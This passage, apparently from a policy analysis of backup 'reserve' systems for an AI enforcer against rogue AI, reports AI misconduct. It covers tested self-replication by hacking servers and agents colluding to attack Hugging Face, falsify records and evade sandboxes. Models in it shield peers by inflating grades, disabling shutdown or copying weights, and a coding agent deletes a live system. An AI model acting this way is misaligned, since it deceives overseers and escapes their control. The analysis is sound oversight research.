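| Copies double every | 1-hour switchover | 1-day switchover | 10-day switchover |
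|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.06 | 4 | About 1 million |
| 2 days | 1.01 | 1.4 | 32 |
| 4 days | 1.01 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

A reserve with limited capacity might never recover from a late start. Suppose there are 100 rogue copies when the enforcer fails, their number doubles every two days, and the reserve can remove 100 copies a day. If the reserve starts after one day, it faces 141 copies, which would produce about 58 more over the next day, so it can reduce their number. After ten days, it would face 3,200 copies, which would produce over 1,300 more in a day, more than it can remove. It can no longer reduce their number once there are about 241 copies, which happens after two and a half days.

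Switchover time also leaves out the delay before officials decide to activate the reserve. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At the same doubling rate, the copies would multiply 32-fold before anyone made that decision. Preventive measures, such as protecting model weights from theft and patching the computers that a rogue AI would break into, avoid this problem because they act before any copies exist.

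### Whether AI can replicate outside tests

There is no confirmed case of an AI system replicating on its own outside tests. In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed incident of any AI escaping human control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, but breaking in is only part of replication. In October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

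That absence is somewhat reassuring, but such replication could be hard to detect. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting it as low from public information and high if regulators can get private data from cloud companies. An AI that runs entirely on local machines leaves fewer traces for outsiders.

Tests provide much stronger evidence that AI systems can replicate. The security lab Palisade Research ran over 1,000 experiments for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. It told models to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy running. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. These closed models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their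 own.

A smaller Qwen model copied its own weights in 33 percent of runs. In a separate trial, one prompt started it on a machine in Canada, and it spread from there to the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the sequence took two hours and 41 minutes.

Palisade's researchers made the task much easier than it would be on the internet. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defensive software, and the prompt named the target. The servers also had enough computing power to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. The researchers think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

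Palisade also built a simulator that applied the measured success rates to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 simulated hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. That may be because success rates fall at later targets. In their other tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against later ones, again excluding refusals.

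Other researchers have studied ways around the shortage of computing power. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus that runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. Anthropic studied whether small models could spread through household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that 15 cheap Android TV boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly. Criminals have already hijacked huge numbers of these devices, including more than 1.8 million in a network called Kimwolf.

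Anthropic found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its systems, so a model that is useful as a reserve may also be able to replicate. Anthropic thinks small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

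Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist, worried that a program might be able to improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider, but said nobody knew how likely it was.

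The academic review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it considered disagreed. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't conflict with the later tests. The review adds that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking irresponsible risks.

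The newer tests show that AIs' limited ability to replicate is a weaker safeguard than it was a year ago, but they provide less evidence about whether an AI would try to replicate without instructions. According to Palisade's paper, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Prevention therefore still has time to work, but the doubling times in the table could become realistic before a government finishes building a reserve.

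### What supporters of a reserve can reply

A hot standby could take over within an hour instead of ten days. In that hour, copies that double every two days would increase by only about 1.5 percent. At the simulator's rate they would more than double, but the simulator leaves out most of the obstacles. The drawback is the cost of running the standby all year.

The growth argument also applies only to failures that let copies spread. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an AI that escapes and gathers resources from one that stays inside an institution but goes beyond its instructions. They consider the second kind the nearer-term priority because it needs no new abilities. In one of their examples, from December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent given a routine repair job deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. If an enforcer failed like this while no rogue AI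 was spreading, a ten-day switchover would weaken protection for ten days but would not let the threat grow 32-fold.

Prevention can fail, too. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempting a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is:

*P*(success) / [*P*(success) + *P*(caught)]

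If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and a 45 percent chance of being caught, an AI that keeps trying has a 10 percent chance of succeeding before it is caught. The real risk could be higher, because the AI might learn from failed attempts that nobody noticed.

Developers may also miss the problem they are trying to prevent. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. The company has added tests, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

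Many preventive measures don't work on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its safeguards. The Qwen models Palisade tested often refused to break into servers, but the researchers could sometimes get them to comply by describing the task as a hacking contest or safety test. Some companies have also loosened their rules. Anthropic no longer includes autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and OpenAI's framework no longer makes releases depend on it.

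Cybernews reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend making systems harder to infect while also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". These efforts could support each other. Under the growth formula, if better security slowed the doubling time from two days to four, the number of copies would grow 5.7-fold during a ten-day switchover instead of 32-fold. Cutting the switchover to five days without improving security would have the same effect. Doing both would reduce the growth to 2.4-fold.

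## Whether the reserve would fail together with the enforcer

A fast switchover is useless if whatever stopped the enforcer has also stopped the reserve. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as several failures with a shared cause, and point out that it can cancel the benefit of a spare. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on these failures, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

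The best-known example came later, from the same industry. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the backup diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one generator in use, an air-cooled machine in a separate building. Some of the others stayed dry but were useless because the water had reached the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but nearly all of them depended on equipment that a single flood could reach.

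An enforcer and its reserve could share a power supply, so one outage could stop both. They could also overlook the same rogue AI because they learned from the same data, or they could cooperate against the people in charge.

### How much a shared cause matters

ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains a common way to quantify the risk that a component and its backup will fail together. Engineers attribute a fraction of the component's failures, β, to causes that would also disable the backup, such as heat or poor maintenance, and treat the rest as random.

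A simplified version works for a reserve. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the enforcer fails in a given year, and *p*₂ the chance that the reserve fails for reasons of its own when officials need it. If a fraction β of the enforcer's failures also disables the reserve, the chance that both fail is about:

β*p*₁ + (1 − β)*p*₁*p*₂

Suppose *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.05. The table gives the chance of a joint failure for three values of β, and the effect of halving either the reserve's own failures or the shared ones.

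| β | Chance that both fail | If *p*₂ is halved | If β is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00145 | 0.00123 | 0.00098 |
| 0.5 | 0.00525 | 0.00513 | 0.00288 |

At a β of 0.5, even a reserve that never failed on its own would reduce the risk only from 0.00525 to 0.005. Halving β helps more than halving *p*₂ whenever β is larger than *p*₂. Officials with a fairly reliable reserve should therefore spend any additional money on separating it from the enforcer, unless they have good reason to think β is already very small.

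A high β also weakens the threat of dismissal. If β is 0.5, the reserve would be unavailable in more than half the cases where officials needed it. In the earlier illustration, that much doubt about the reserve removed most of the deterrent.

Running three active enforcers doesn't avoid the problem. They provided full protection 99.3 percent of the time, assuming they failed independently. If a shared cause stopped all three 1 percent of the time, they could provide full protection at most 99 percent of the time.

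Using a single β is a simplification, because β depends on the cause of the failure. A reserve that runs a rival's model in another city may have a β near zero for power cuts but a high one for a trick that fools most language models. An attacker can also raise β by preparing to hit both systems at once.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million runs.

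Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The versions were reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more versions failed. Given how often each version failed, about 126 such tests would be expected if the failures were independent.

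In the detailed results, a program's own reliability was a poor guide to its value as a backup. Program 8 failed 323 of the million tests. Program 20, from the other university, failed 936, including all 323 that program 8 failed, so it would never have worked as a reserve for program 8. Program 22 was the least reliable in the experiment, with 9,656 failures, but it failed only 36 of those 323 tests and would have worked as the reserve 89 percent of the time.

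About half of all the faults affected two or more programs, and these shared mistakes tended to be subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form. More than one programmer remembered that 0 degrees means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that interest in the method has revived now that AI can write extra versions cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though,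 there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was with the students' programs.

### Language models make similar mistakes

A rival company's model may still make mistakes similar to the enforcer's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

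Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on their errors somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by more than 13. On the second, sharing a company had a slightly larger effect than accuracy. This weakens the case for using a rival's model as a reserve, because the capability that gives it high coverage also tends to make its mistakes more like the enforcer's.

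Models with different owners can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't estimate β, which depends on how often the reserve is wrong at all when the enforcer is. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) come closer by measuring how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into groups of similar accuracy and compared only models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching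 to a different type of architecture might not be enough to fix this.

A reserve similar to the enforcer would also be a poor check on its work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A reserve that tended to miss the same errors as the enforcer might likewise approve its mistakes.

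Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Voting is therefore a doubtful way to combine several enforcers.

But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, though nobody could tell which from the answers alone. This is more encouraging for enforcement, because when a hot reserve disagrees with the enforcer, officials can investigate instead of taking a vote. The drawback is that there would be more false alarms with each system allowed to raise them.

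None of these studies tested models on finding rogue AI. They show that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, but an exam question has a fixed set of tempting wrong answers, and overlooking a hidden program may be quite a different kind of mistake. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they found correlations rather than causes.

People seem to be a better source of variety. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. A human team wouldn't be free of shared errors, however, since Knight and Leveson's programmers made them too.

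### Flaws that related models pass on

An older model from the enforcer's developer might also share the enforcer's hidden flaws, because developers often train one model on the output of another (distillation). In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this can transmit traits that nobody can see in the training data. They made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well, though the numbers had nothing to do with animals. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

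An enforcer trained on its predecessor's output could therefore have inherited a hidden fault from the same model that officials kept in reserve. Removing suspicious examples from the training data might not have prevented this. Because hidden traits pass only between models with a common starting point, a rival's model is probably safer from them, although distillation could still teach it the enforcer's visible habits and errors.

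### Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate

Two AI systems might also fail together on purpose, not just by accident through a shared blind spot. For instance, a reserve could hide the enforcer's misconduct or refuse to replace it. A fixed β doesn't describe this well, because the systems could fail together more often once they found a way to communicate.

The best evidence that a reserve could fail together with the enforcer comes from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a service they all used. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on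 a shared message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Many had accidentally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. One agent did much of the coordinating and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Recruiters persuaded other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information.

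When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported a second case of this kind, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on a German website over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. Blocking private channels between an enforcer and its reserve would therefore not stop them from communicating if both could write to the open internet.

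A cold reserve can't exchange messages while it is switched off, but it could read old ones when it starts. Agents that arrived late on the OpenAI board found instructions and research already there and joined the work. An enforcer could leave similar material in the incident files that a reserve reads first. Those files might also be false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified the record of what they did, although every instance METR saw was a small-scale test. Officials would be wise to start the reserve on raw data from sensors that the enforcer can't alter, and to give it the enforcer's own notes later, if at all.

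The case is weaker evidence about a rival's model, because all the agents came from one developer and many had the same reason to cheat. An enforcer and a rival's model competing for a contract would have less in common. METR also found that when agents planned to falsify their records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

The investigators spent only six days on site, covered only part of July, and couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals didn't affect its conclusions.

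The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests that led to the attack. One agent described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent's review of the same act suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was. METR had no evidence that either agent had played down the act deliberately. But a government that used a close relative of the enforcer to investigate it would also risk having misconduct played down, even without any collusion.

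### Models that shield other models

An honest report from a hot reserve that monitors the enforcer could lead officials to shut the enforcer down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper, tested how eight leading models behave in similar situations. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another AI's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the other AI's shutdown. In others, it had to clear files from a server that held the other AI's weights.

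All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another machine. Some cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the other AI. The models only read about their past dealings with it in documents they came across during the task.

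The highest rate was 99 percent, but rates varied widely with the model and the scenario. Models protected AIs that had cooperated with them more often than those that hadn't. This is a reason not to rely on a hot reserve for an impartial verdict on the enforcer after the two have worked closely together for months.

The causes are uncertain, though officials would need accurate reports regardless. According to a later Fortune (2026) article, the researchers suggested that models may imitate human loyalty, dislike harming other agents in general, or feel something like solidarity with other AIs. Other researchers repeated part of the experiment with five of the models and confirmed that cooperative peers got more protection, though some of the rates were quite different. When they replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade, four models protected the human about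 as much as they had protected the AI, which counts against solidarity among AIs as the explanation.

The tests used staged tasks with invented companies and gave each model only one colleague and one decision, and developers have since released newer models. The tests are still closer to a reserve's job than any exam, and they suggest two precautions. One is not to tell the reserve whose work it is checking or what will happen if the work is bad. The other is to base dismissal on several kinds of evidence, so that one lenient grade can't prevent it.

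### What the enforcer and the reserve might share

A government could look for common causes of failure one layer at a time. The table gives a judgement for each type of reserve, assuming that the enforcer is a frontier model running in commercial data centres.

| Layer | Older or weaker AI | Human team | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly shared if the developer is the same | Not shared | Partly shared, since developers use much of the same public text |
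| Distillation | Shared if either model learned from the other | Not shared | Possibly shared |
| Chips | Probably shared | Shared only by the team's tools | Probably shared |
| Cloud | Shared unless the reserve has its own machines | Shared only by the team's tools | Possibly shared if hosted, not if run locally |
| Credentials | Shared unless issued separately | Shared unless issued separately | Shared unless issued separately |
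| Detection feeds | Shared unless the reserve has its own sensors | Shared unless the team has its own sensors | Shared unless the reserve has its own sensors |

The human team shares fewer layers with the enforcer, but it could easily come to share more. If its analysts use an AI assistant built on the enforcer's model, they may adopt that model's blind spots. To stay independent, the team might need a different assistant from the one that works best with the enforcer.

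Sharing credentials or detection feeds with the enforcer poses the same risk for every type of reserve, because the risk depends on how the government sets up the system. If the enforcer manages the accounts that the reserve would use, it could lock the reserve out, and so could anyone who stole the enforcer's passwords. If both systems rely on one feed of alerts, anyone who cuts off that feed stops both from receiving alerts. Separate accounts are cheap, and although separate sensors cost more, a few in the most important places might be enough to reveal that the main feed had gone wrong.

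Chips are harder to separate, because only a few companies design chips that can run large models. A flaw in one company's hardware or its control software could affect both the enforcer and the reserve, even if they had nothing else in common. A government could keep the reserve on older chips from another maker, though it would run somewhat more slowly. Sharing a cloud provider is easier to avoid, since a local copy of an open-weight model doesn't need one.

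Separating the reserve from the enforcer in some respects does little good if they still share something that can disable both. A reserve built on a rival developer's model, with its own training data, sensors and accounts, would still fail along with the enforcer if both ran in a data centre that lost power. At Fukushima, some backup generators stayed dry but couldn't supply power because the electrical panels that distributed it had flooded.

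### Measuring independence in advance

An inventory of suppliers, base models and data sources is a sensible start, but it wouldn't have revealed the link between the Google and Writer models. Officials would therefore also need to test how the enforcer and the reserve fail.

They could plant harmless imitations of rogue AI and record which ones each system misses. Suppose there are 1,000 of these test cases, and the enforcer and the reserve each miss 100. If they failed independently, they would both miss about 10 of the same cases. If they both miss 55, the reserve has failed in 55 percent of the cases where the enforcer failed, against the 10 percent that its own record would predict. If *m* is the share of the enforcer's misses that the reserve also misses, and *q* is the reserve's overall miss rate, a rough estimate of β is:

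(*m* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Here that is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure gives the same number for yes-or-no answers from two systems with equal error rates.

Overlap is harder to measure when the enforcer rarely fails. If it misses only 1 percent of test cases, 1,000 cases produce just 10 failures. With a β of 0.1 and the reserve's own failure rate at 5 percent, the reserve would have about a one-in-five chance of catching all 10, and officials would then see no overlap. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for extremely reliable software no practical amount of testing can justify the assumption that different versions fail independently. Officials could use harder test cases to produce more failures, but the overlap on those cases might differ from the overlap on ordinary ones.

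Physical and administrative links are easier to test, because officials can cause the failure themselves. They could disconnect one data centre, cancel the enforcer's credentials or feed it false alerts for an hour, and check whether the reserve still works. Such a drill would also reveal links missing from the inventory.

To test for favouritism, officials could give the reserve identical samples of bad work, some labelled as the enforcer's and some as an unfamiliar system's, and vary whether the reserve expects a shutdown to follow. More generous grades for the enforcer's samples would show favouritism. Equal grades would be less conclusive, since some models in the peer-preservation experiments behaved well only when they thought people were watching. Officials would also have to repeat all these tests after every major update, because new training data can unintentionally make the two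 systems more alike.

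## Whether an unused reserve stays able to take over

A reserve that shares nothing with the enforcer can still fail when officials need it. Parts break without anyone noticing, staff forget skills they don't use, and rogue AI improves while the reserve goes without updates. Officials can address each of these problems, but the easiest way to keep a reserve up to date is to give it the enforcer's work, which also makes it less independent.

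### Faults that stay hidden

A switched-off reserve looks the same whether or not it works, whereas an active enforcer that breaks stops doing its job, and somebody probably notices. Engineers therefore run proof tests, which reveal hidden faults, and calculate the average share of the time between tests that a system would be unable to work. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, treat this share as the chance that a safety system can't respond when needed.

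Suppose faults arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, every test finds them all, and staff repair them at once. The chance that the reserve has broken by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Zio (2024) integrates this chance over the test interval *T* and divides by *T*, which gives an average unavailability of:

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

When λ*T* is small, this is close to λ*T*/2, because a fault that occurs at a random moment stays hidden for half an interval on average. The table uses an invented rate of 0.5 faults per year, or one every two years.

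| Time between tests | Average share of time unavailable | Chance of a hidden fault just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 4% |
| 3 months | 6% | 12% |
| 1 year | 21% | 39% |
| 5 years | 63% | 92% |

The difference between monthly and yearly tests is large enough to affect the enforcer's behaviour. In the earlier illustration, a reserve with 60 percent coverage lowered the misconduct that officials would tolerate to 45. If officials allow for hidden faults, they would tolerate about 46 with monthly tests and 58 with yearly ones.

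The last column is a reason to vary the test dates, because an enforcer that knew its reserve was tested every January could predict that the reserve would be weakest in December.

### What tests miss and what they break

Real tests miss some defects. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term for defects that a test doesn't check for. For example, a team might test its reserve every month on archived incidents and never discover that the reserve's passwords no longer work on the live network.

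Even a small gap of this kind matters over several years. Suppose monthly tests detect four-fifths of the faults in the illustration, and the rest stay hidden until officials replace the whole reserve after five years. The reserve would be unavailable about 23 percent of the time on average, slightly more than with one complete test a year. Officials would therefore gain more from one thorough annual test than from monthly partial ones, though they could do both.

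Testing also takes the reserve out of service. If each test and any repairs take an average time *d*, total unavailability is roughly:

λ*T*/2 + *d*/*T*

The share of time the reserve is unavailable is lowest when *T* = √(2*d*/λ). If a test takes the reserve out of service for one day on average, the best interval in the illustration is 38 days, which leaves the reserve unavailable about 5 percent of the time. Weekly tests would raise this to about 15 percent, because the reserve would spend more time being tested.

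An AI reserve has an advantage over a diesel engine because staff can copy the model and test the copy on other machines while the original stays ready. Testing the copy doesn't check the original's hardware, accounts or network connections, so staff would still have to interrupt the reserve now and then to test those.

People can also make mistakes during tests, such as testing the wrong component, or reconnecting the right one incorrectly and leaving it worse off. *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, by McWilliams and Martz, includes four types of human error in its calculation of how often to inspect the standby systems of nuclear plants. Its model also includes a device that announces some failures as they happen. A warm reserve could similarly send a regular signal that it is running and can reach the network, so that tests would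 only be needed for less obvious faults.

### Generators and ventilators

Nuclear plants have decades of experience with machines that must start after months of doing nothing. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, examined emergency diesel generators at US plants from 1998 to 2022 and separately counted failures to start, failures to take up load, and failures after more than an hour of running. Over the most recent ten years, the main emergency generators became less likely to fail at starting or taking up load, and spent less time out of service. The generators for one emergency cooling system, however, became more likely to fail to start. Standby equipment can stay reliable for decades with enough attention, but each type of equipment needs it.

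Most of what engineers know about these generators comes from tests, and Ma raises the concern that tests may not predict how the generators perform in a real emergency. US plants also keep portable generators, which they rarely test for more than an hour. An enforcement reserve could have the same problem. An hour's test would show that the model loads and can read alerts, but in a real emergency the reserve might have to work for weeks, with tired staff and a rogue AI that had begun to adapt.

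A test can also break a machine that already has a fault. Nuclear Engineering International describes an emergency generator at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland in which foreign material caused a cylinder to fail during routine testing. The test exposed a fault that might otherwise have appeared during a blackout, but running the engine probably also turned that fault into a breakdown.

Part of a reserve can become unavailable because the arrangements for maintaining it are neglected, as happened with the US stockpile of ventilators. In April 2020, when hospitals were short of ventilators for Covid-19 patients, The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 stockpiled machines were unavailable because their maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. According to 24x7 Magazine, the contract with Vyaire Medical ran out at the end of August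 2019, and the next contractor, Agiliti, officially took over in January 2020.

The government disputed this account. In a CNN report carried by KVIA, the health department said 16,600 ventilators were serviced and working, and the other 2,000 or so were in routine maintenance. It promised to have them ready by the end of April. On either account, about one ventilator in nine was unavailable at the start of the month, when states were asking for thousands. But a ventilator that has missed a service isn't necessarily broken, so the case is better evidence about contracts than about how fast idle machines decay.

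ASPR, which runs the stockpile, says in *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance* that a contractor services every ventilator once a year, although the manufacturer recommends servicing only every two years. A good schedule doesn't keep equipment working unless someone is under contract to follow it. An AI reserve would depend on more contracts than a ventilator does, including contracts for computers, software licences and specialist staff.

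### How fast people lose unused skills

A human team can lose its ability to take over even if all its equipment works. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combines 189 data points from 53 articles on how well people performed after a period without practice. It measures the loss as *d*, the change in average performance since the end of training divided by the standard deviation. If *d* is −1, the average person performs about as well as someone who was at the 16th percentile when training ended.

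People lost almost no skill within a day. After more than a year, the loss was about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, though only three data points covered so long a gap. In between, the average loss was about 1 standard deviation for gaps of one to seven days but only 0.65 for gaps of one to three months. The tasks differed from study to study, and 88 percent of the data came from laboratories, so these figures don't show how one person's skill fades.

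The average loss was 0.75 for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones. Performance measured by accuracy fell by 1.00, about three times as much as performance measured by speed. These results are worrying for an enforcement team, because finding a hidden rogue AI is cognitive work that depends heavily on accuracy. Arthur and colleagues give the example of military reservists, who may train only once or twice a year but have to perform soon after being called up.

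A newer and much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who didn't use a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that rate, an analyst who practised every three months would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation between sessions, and one who practised once a year would lose almost one.

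Enforcement work involves little physical movement, so skill at it might decay faster than this. But people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A rusty team might be adequate again after a week of real work, provided the rogue AI hadn't spread too far by then.

### Doctors who worked alongside AI

In those studies people stopped practising. The staff of a warm reserve might instead keep working beside the enforcer and come to rely on it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

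Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI detection tool on some days but not others at the end of 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

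The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and focused without it, but other explanations are possible. The patients differed between the two periods, although adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance. If the heavier workload or a change in patients lowered detection both with and without AI, the headline figure may overstate the decline in the doctors' skills.

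A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

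| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This doesn't rule out a modest decline, particularly because some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

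Other work tends to support the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after they began using AI, though without AI they might have improved over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

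It is therefore reasonable to worry that working beside AI erodes skills, but this is far from established. All these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, with or without AI. Analysts who did no enforcement for two years would be more like the people in the studies of unused skills, where the evidence of loss is much stronger.

### How a stored model falls behind

A stored model keeps what it learned because its weights don't wear out, and staff can compare the file with a copy to check that it hasn't changed. But security certificates expire, network owners replace their equipment, and the programs the model uses to scan computers stop working after an update. The model's knowledge of threats also ends at its training date unless somebody gives it newer information.

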